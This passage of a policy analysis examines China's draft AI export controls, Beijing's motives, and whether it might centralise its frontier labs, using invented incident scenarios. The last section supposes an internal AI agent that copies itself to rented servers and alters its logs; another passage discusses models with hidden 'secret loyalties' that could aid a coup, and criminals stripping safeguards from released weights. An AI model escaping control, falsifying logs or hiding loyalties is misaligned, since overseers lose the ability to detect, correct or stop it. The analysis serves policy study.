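The agent thresholds measure planning, coordination and tool use. An agent that scores well on all three might be harder to control, but a very good office assistant would also meet the thresholds. 荣 expects the thresholds to affect productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A separate item covers fast decision-making systems that beat more than 90% of people at standard games and can direct at least ten units. 荣 connects this item with defence technology. None of these measures would show whether an agent resists being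 shut down.

The announcement does not require labs to test for dangerous capabilities in general, and the AI items that the ministry and 荣 describe do not cover help with biological weapons. In the biomedicine part of the same document, the drafters proposed a ban on exporting certain technology for handling pathogens and gave biosecurity as the reason. But a lab could still need no licence for a model that gives excellent advice on pathogens, provided the model was small enough and outside the top ten.

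The list also covers solar technologies such as polysilicon, which do not raise fears of escaping human control. The ministry still cites national security as a reason for restricting their export, pointing to the use of solar power in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. China leads the world in solar manufacturing and wants to keep its lead. AI's inclusion in the same catalogue is therefore poor evidence that officials see it as a uniquely dangerous technology.

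Beijing has used the catalogue in a commercial dispute before. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. That gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

### Official and outside explanations

The spokesperson called the changes routine and said they were not aimed at any country. The spokesperson's first reason for the AI changes was safety, including the technology's "inherent and derivative" risks and the need to keep it under human control. TC260 uses the same terms in its safety frameworks, and Xi used them in Shanghai. The other reason was to encourage openness and cooperation, which helps explain the automatic licences.

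Yuyuan Tantian drew a contrast with Washington, accusing it of dividing the world into camps. But the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A misused model is just as dangerous when its user lives in a member country, so the promise has more to do with winning friends than preventing accidents.

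Party media were more direct about rivalry, or at least about keeping technology at home. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said updating the catalogue was necessary for national security and to keep core technologies from leaving the country. 荣 concludes that Chinese AI governance has entered a stage of "technology sovereignty first" (技术主权优先).

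Foreign observers mostly see rivalry as the motive. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the proposal as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which discusses the summer meetings, argues that China wants control of its models because the world's reliance on them gives it leverage. That leverage depends on being able to cut users off, which China cannot do once they have downloaded the weights, so the argument works better for hosted and unreleased models.

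A speaker from the consultancy Trivium China said that Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, the "big, scary cybersecurity questions" around them, and controllability. That fits the draft better than rivalry alone, because it can explain both the ban on malicious-code technology and the easy path for open weights. Competitiveness seems to have taken priority on most points in this draft. Companies had a chance to press for that, and two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

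### The talks with Washington

China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it, according to Concordia AI. In September, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and biological risks shortly before further talks. When the commerce ministry proposed its export controls in October, its spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control.

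The talks are some evidence of a safety motive. Rival governments can gain from cooperating on a danger that threatens both of them, such as loss of control over AI. Beijing would have less reason to keep raising the subject if it thought Americans had invented it to slow China down.

But Beijing could want the talks for other reasons, such as relief from American chip controls or recognition as an equal. 荣 sees the export list as leverage in negotiations over AI governance. The timing of the CAC's warnings suggests they may also have been meant partly for an American audience. An agreement that obliged Chinese labs to share test results or report serious failures would be stronger evidence of concern about safety than statements about human control, because it would impose a burden at home, while the statements require very little of Beijing.

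### How much power over release?

For now, companies must notify the ministry before certain transfers. The announcement lists no grounds for refusing a registration, but an official could presumably delay one, and a company that needs the government's goodwill would probably wait. An analyst quoted in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) thinks the registrations clarify the route abroad for general-purpose open models. A start-up founder said smaller firms had previously had to guess the limits and so had been cautious.

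If the ministries adopt the draft as written, they will gain the power to block some exports, mainly unpublished frontier models installed on foreign customers' servers, licences for the underlying technology, and foreign takeovers. They will have much less power over open release, because they have promised to license it almost automatically. They will have no power over training or over models that a lab uses internally.

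The commerce ministry could tighten the system quite easily, because it can revise the catalogue without a new law. Moving the most capable open models from automatic to ordinary licences would let officials decide, case by case, which weights Chinese labs may publish. That is the most important release decision a lab makes. But officials would still be judging whether the technology should leave China. A lab denied a licence because its model was too good at hacking could still offer that model in Shanghai, as long as its chatbot passed the content tests.

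## Could these fears lead Beijing to centralise its frontier labs?

The commerce ministry can delay the export of some models, and the CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but no official yet decides what a lab trains or how it uses a model internally. A government that badly feared a catastrophe might want one authority to make those decisions for every frontier lab. That fear is a good reason to license the release of dangerous models and guard the most capable ones, but a much weaker reason to merge or buy the labs. The party's concern for its own safety is a reason to keep several labs in competition.

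### From dangerous models to a single authority

The argument for centralisation runs as follows:

1. Some AI models could help people cause mass harm, or could cause it themselves.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
3. A private lab would bear only a small part of the cost of a disaster.
4. Officials can watch a few sites more easily than many.
5. The state should therefore concentrate frontier work under one authority.

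The four premises are all at least partly true, but most of them support something milder than the conclusion.

The Cairo Review cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the general public as evidence of the danger. A lab that withholds a model in this way has accepted the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. DeepSeek accepted it too in December 2026, when it promised to hold back the weights of any model that fails its red-line analysis. However, the DeepSeek model that outside testers examined that autumn could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. To find out when a Chinese model becomes able to do so, officials need compulsory tests, which they can impose without running the lab.

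Nobody can recall weights once they are published, which gives the state a reason to control publication. An official who can refuse a licence prevents a release just as well as an owner who forbids it. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, so for a few very capable models the state might want custody, meaning that it keeps the weights in a secure facility and decides who may use them. A company could still own such a model and earn money from it.

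ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sketches three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model comparable to Mythos. The lab might release it with little state intervention. Ministries might get it first, then trusted companies, and consumers only later and in a limited form. Or the model might stay inside the labs and ministries, and everyone else would hear only rumours. The last two would give the state great power over the model without changing who owns the company.

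Invented figures can illustrate the claim about costs. Suppose a company worth 600 billion yuan expects to earn 2 billion from publishing a model, and publication carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the country 10 trillion. The expected damage is 10 billion yuan, so the country is worse off on average if the model is published. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 0.6 billion, and it still expects to gain 1.4 billion by publishing.

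A regulator can correct this by refusing permission, requiring insurance or threatening the executives personally. State ownership might correct it less than expected. The official in charge of a state lab would not pay the 10 trillion yuan either, and might win promotion for beating the Americans. Angela Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, warns that if the American government took a stake in an AI lab, the government might hesitate to act against the company on safety. Chinese officials could face the same conflict of interest.

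Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) partly supports the idea that fewer sites are easier to watch. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could protect it better, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project might be no easier to guard than several small ones.

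China has only six frontier labs, few enough for a small team to inspect. Officials would learn much more from starting regular inspections of unreleased models than from merging the six labs into one. Merging them could still help with testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation, along with training and everyday use, among the work that needs scarce advanced chips. A single authority could reserve chips for evaluation, although a state data centre could also lend them to testers without a merger.

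| Danger | Power that would address it | What a merger or ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested a model for dangerous abilities | Compulsory outside tests | Little |
| A lab publishes dangerous weights | A licence to publish | Little |
| Thieves take the weights | Security rules or state custody | Direct command of staff and buildings |
| Profit outweighs the lab's share of the risk | Permits, insurance and penalties | An official's incentives in place of a shareholder's |
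| Labs cut corners to beat each other | Common limits on training | An end to the race inside China |

The strongest argument for actually merging the labs is that it would reduce racing between them. Forethought expects a single project to have this effect, but notes that regulation could too, and that competing labs have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger would not end the race with the United States, and might speed it up if Washington responded with a merger of its own.

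The case for centralising the labs would be stronger if AI improved so quickly that a lab could train a dangerous model between two inspections. Officials might then want to approve every large training run in advance, or have one team do them all. Even then, they would need authority over the chips and the engineers' work more than the company's shares.

### Steering before seizure

A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will steer its labs for as long as it can and seize one only if steering fails. It argues that Chinese officials can compel cooperation more easily than American ones, but that compulsion does not produce the best models. They are therefore more likely to build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing centres, purchasing, standards and evaluations around private labs than to absorb the labs.

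The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

| Condition | Main motive |
|---|---|
| A lab or model becomes indispensable while the company resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters | Party control, with some rivalry |
| A major incident involves cyberattack, biological help, large-scale unrest or political information that regulators cannot contain | Safety and stability |
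| War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's computing power | Rivalry |
| American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on firms whose incentives differ from the state's | Rivalry |
| Labs escape state control of computing power through offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital | Rivalry and party control |

The essay calls the American breakthrough perhaps the most important of these. Only the incident condition is mainly about safety or stability, and it covers both help with a biological weapon and a leak of banned political information. If this list is right, fear of catastrophe could lead to a state takeover of the labs, but it is not the most likely cause.

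The list is one analyst's judgement, but Beijing has behaved as the essay predicts on foreign capital, where officials dealt with the problem by getting companies to reorganise themselves. Many Chinese start-ups have a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, which lets them take foreign investment. According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), the Shanghai developer StepFun dismantled this structure in April 2026 under regulatory pressure, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same.

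No Chinese AI lab seems to be indispensable to the military yet, either. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies already use Anthropic's models. The Chinese military would have a much stronger reason to want control of DeepSeek if it could not plan operations without the company's help.

According to the essay, even if one of the conditions arose, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, more party influence inside the company, compulsory access to its models, control over its chips, partnerships with state labs, limits on foreign access and direct instructions. It would formally nationalise a firm only if these measures failed, or if the firm became both central and unmanageable.

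Johnson's account suggests that centralisation need not wait for a crisis. He says planning is already becoming more centralised, and he places the pursuit of AGI within what the party calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), under which it mobilises ministries, elite laboratories and companies for one technological goal. But this kind of central direction still relies on several firms. The state's role is to build computing centres, fund research and set standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the breakthroughs into working products.

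### What one national lab would cost

Losing talent is the most obvious risk of centralisation. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers, slow down and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. It takes Beijing's policies on pay, recruitment and movement between companies and institutes as signs that officials know this. Travel controls, which the state already imposes on some engineers, could keep them in China but would not stop them from taking easier jobs there, such as at a bank. Putting all the chips in a single lab would speed the work up and bureaucracy would slow it down, and Forethought does not think anyone can say which effect would be larger.

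This objection assumes that China's leaders want speed. If they feared losing control of AI more than they feared falling behind the United States, a slower national project would be an advantage. So far they have put growth first, so they probably take the essay's warning seriously. They would take it less seriously after a frightening accident.

State ownership would also make it harder for officials to avoid blame for a disaster. If a private lab caused one, they could arrest its managers and present themselves as the public's protectors. The party might still be blamed, since the CAC publishes the list of approved chatbots and a grieving family might not care who owned the lab, but a regulator could say that the company hid its test results. The same worry may make officials reluctant to license model weights at all, because every licence would carry an official's approval. It is safer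 for their careers to leave the decision to DeepSeek's ethics committee.

Merging the labs into one could make the theft of a dangerous model less likely, but it would also create a single point of failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of six labs has an independent 2% chance per year of having its best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 11%. If one heavily guarded national lab had a 5% chance, despite attracting more spies, the merger would more than halve the risk that a dangerous model gets out. But a theft or an act of sabotage there would affect the whole national programme rather than a sixth of it.

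A government that mainly feared misuse should care most about the first effect, and one that mainly feared America should care more about the second. Beijing could reduce both risks by keeping several sites under one authority, each with separate staff and security. This would still be centralisation, because one office would make the decisions, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made a single site attractive.

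### Why the party might prefer several labs

Forethought's main reason for doubting a merger is that it would concentrate power. One project would have the most advanced AI to itself, with no competitor whose experts could expose wrongdoing. Forethought also worries about "secret loyalties", hidden behaviour that would make a model serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone. A few insiders at a single lab could install such behaviour more easily, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect it. In the worst case, the insiders could use the system to help stage a coup.

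Forethought had the United States in mind, but the danger might worry a Chinese leader more. Whoever controlled the only frontier lab might have better surveillance, cyberweapons and advice than anyone else in the country, including the Politburo. China has no independent courts or elections that could check that person, so the party's own officials would have to. The person might be a founder like Liang Wenfeng, but could equally be a minister or a general.

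Xi could put the lab under a party commission that he chairs and appoint a loyal director. This would help against open disobedience, but less against a hidden loyalty in the model, because neither Xi nor the director could find one by reading the billions of numbers in its weights. They would have to trust the lab's engineers. If there were a second lab of similar ability, its engineers could at least examine the first lab's model.

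Rulers who fear coups often divide their armies and intelligence services so that no commander can move against them alone. Having several AI labs could serve a similar purpose. If one lab resisted an instruction, officials could send its chips and government contracts to another, so any one lab would be unlikely to meet the essay's condition of being both indispensable and defiant. Competitors would also have a reason to report each other's failures. The phrase "managed pluralism", which Yu (2026) uses in *China's Approach to AI*, suits an arrangement in which several labs compete on terms the state sets.

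However, the labs share investors. WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five of the independent developers it examined, and Alibaba in three. If the party wants competing labs as a safeguard, it has to worry about a large shareholder that links them.

Fear of catastrophe favours having fewer labs, because each one is another place where an accident or theft could happen, but regime security favours keeping more than one, because a single lab could become a rival to the party. A government with both fears might close or merge the weaker developers and keep two or three strong ones under a common regulator. If Beijing did this, the number of labs it kept would be good evidence of how it weighed the two fears.

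### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, is a recent test of whether the state wants to own a frontier lab. DIGITIMES reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% before the outside investors came in. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder with more than a third of a company can block major changes such as a merger.

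Liang led DeepSeek's first funding round himself, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of roughly 50 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The battery maker CATL put in 5 billion. Some people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round.

The national AI fund put in much less but was the only outside investor to keep a vote. It could also sell its stake at any time (陈, 2026, *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*). The others invested through a partnership that Liang manages, and got early financial information and priority in later rounds. Liang's team insisted on knowing who was behind each investing fund.

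State money became much more important in the second round, which closed in October. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, CITIC Securities and the investment bank CICC each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网. All 31 new investors, including these five, joined another partnership, which holds 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages this partnership.

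State investors supplied about 28.5 billion yuan of the second round, which valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan. Including the national fund's earlier stake, they hold nearly 5% of the company. But only the national fund has a vote of its own, and its share after the November registration was 0.39%, according to 程. Liang's direct and indirect holding had fallen from 81.6% in August to about 67.4%, but he kept control.

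The state's investors did not get special treatment in the negotiations either. 程 reports that one of them stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure, and that DeepSeek told investors who asked for better terms that there was no room to negotiate. Beijing could presumably have made Liang more flexible if it had wanted to use this round to take over the company.

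Zhang's explanation of the national fund's investment has little to do with safety. Writing in June, before the final terms were known, she compared the Chinese state to the operator of a large digital platform. The state attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. The 60-billion-yuan AI fund grew out of the state's third semiconductor fund, and she expects it to pursue the same goal of self-sufficiency. A stake in DeepSeek helps the state match the company's models to Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Developers around the world use those models, so this could also create demand for the chips.

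The terms fit Zhang's account quite well, since a platform operator does not need to own the shops on its platform. But her account still has to explain what the stake achieves, because DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Huawei's chips, and a vote of less than half a percent cannot compel it to continue. The stake may matter more as a sign of official approval, or as a way for the fund to hear about problems early. None of the reported terms gives the state a say in what DeepSeek trains, how it tests a model or when it publishes the weights.

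The voting control of DeepSeek's founder, Liang, barely changed when the state's share rose from 2% of one funding round to 27% of the next. A sceptic could still see the rise as the start of a gradual takeover, but officials have stronger ways to influence him. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027, which would need the approval of Chinese regulators. They can stop a listing quickly, as they did with Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020. DeepSeek also suspended its second funding round in July 2026. Fan and Li (2026) report that this came days after remarks attributed to Liang about AI competition with the United States had gone viral. It is not clear that the remarks caused the delay or that officials were involved. If officials were involved, they were able to influence the company while the state held only 0.28% of it.

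### A cyberattack with a Chinese model

Suppose an invented Chinese lab called Heron publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Criminals download it, remove its safeguards and use it to attack the system that many Chinese hospitals use for patient records. Three hundred hospitals lose access to their records for a week, and some patients die. Investigators trace the attack to Heron's model.

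On the first day, most of the useful work would be ordinary cyberdefence. Hospitals would disconnect their computers while engineers looked for the flaw and police looked for the attackers. The CAC could suspend Heron's chatbot, and officials could tell Chinese websites to take down the weights. They could also stop Heron's leading engineers from travelling abroad. None of this would stop the attack, because the criminals would be running their own copy. Officials would have good reason not to arrest the engineers, who would know the model's behaviour best.

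During the first month, regulators could question Heron about its training data and algorithms under the existing rules for public chatbots. The industry ministry's testers could check whether other Chinese models can carry out the same attack. If officials informally asked all six frontier labs to stop publishing weights, the labs would probably comply, since each depends on the government's goodwill. The commerce ministry would know about some planned releases from its export registrations. If the ministry's proposed catalogue was in force by then, it could also start requiring ordinary licences for the most capable open models.

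Within a year, Beijing could turn these emergency instructions into a permanent system. It could require outsiders to test each frontier model with its safeguards removed, and require labs to get a licence before publishing it. The planned AI law would be an obvious place to create the licence. Beijing could also use the 2026 ethics measures to send the largest training runs to expert review, and give state-funded computing power only to labs that passed. Officials might take custody of the models with the strongest hacking abilities and let hospitals, banks and power companies use them to find flaws in their own systems first.

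All of this would leave Heron in private hands. A merger with the other labs would let one management decide how to use all their chips and engineers, and would end the commercial race to publish. State ownership would let the government appoint Heron's managers, take its profits and close it without dealing with other shareholders. Neither would retrieve the copies of the weights already released. For the hospitals, a takeover could at most prevent another release, which refusing a licence would also do.

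Beijing might still take Heron over to show an angry public that it had acted, or because Heron had ignored earlier warnings. The attack would meet the Cairo Review's condition of a major incident. Ignoring warnings might persuade officials that milder measures had failed, though it would not meet the separate condition about resisting guidance, because the state could do without Heron.

### A political scandal and a runaway system

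A scandal over a chatbot's answers would be much easier to contain. Suppose that, just before a party congress, Heron's chatbot tells millions of users that a senior leader has fled the country. The company could block the leader's name within minutes, and the CAC could take the service offline. Screenshots would spread on social media, but censors there have long experience of removing them. Over the next month, Heron would retrain the model and probably replace some managers. A year later, the company might have stricter tests to pass and a state-backed shareholder with a seat on a subsidiary's board.

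The party might punish this more harshly than the attack on the hospitals, because it would see it as a threat to its rule. But anger over the scandal would not make centralisation more useful. The state can already switch off a service that runs on a company's servers. And if every Chinese chatbot ran on the same national model, the false story might appear in all of them at once.

Loss of control would strain the existing system most. Suppose Heron has an agent that only its own staff use. The agent copies itself to rented servers and alters its logs, and the engineers discover this nine days later. The registration rules do not cover a system that Heron never offered to the public, and the export rules were not designed for such an incident. The voluntary incident guidelines of 2025 do not mention loss of control. Officials might not hear about the problem until Heron chose to tell them.

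Within a day of learning about the agent, Chinese officials could order data centres to shut down the rented servers and have state-owned telecoms companies cut the servers' connections. Within a month they could tell every lab to pause work on similar agents. They would then want a lasting way to catch the next case before it spread, such as inspectors inside the labs, a duty to report incidents within hours and approval for each large training run. A copy on a foreign server would be beyond their reach, so they might also need help from Washington.

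Of these incidents, the runaway agent gives Beijing the best reason to centralise. The danger appears before any release, so licensing releases would come too late, and each additional lab is another place where it could happen. Putting training under one authority would be a reasonable response. State ownership of the labs would help less, because the main problem here is that people who knew about the danger had a reason to hide it. Heron's managers might keep quiet to protect the company's value, but the director of a state lab might do the same to protect a career, and no competitor would be likely to notice.
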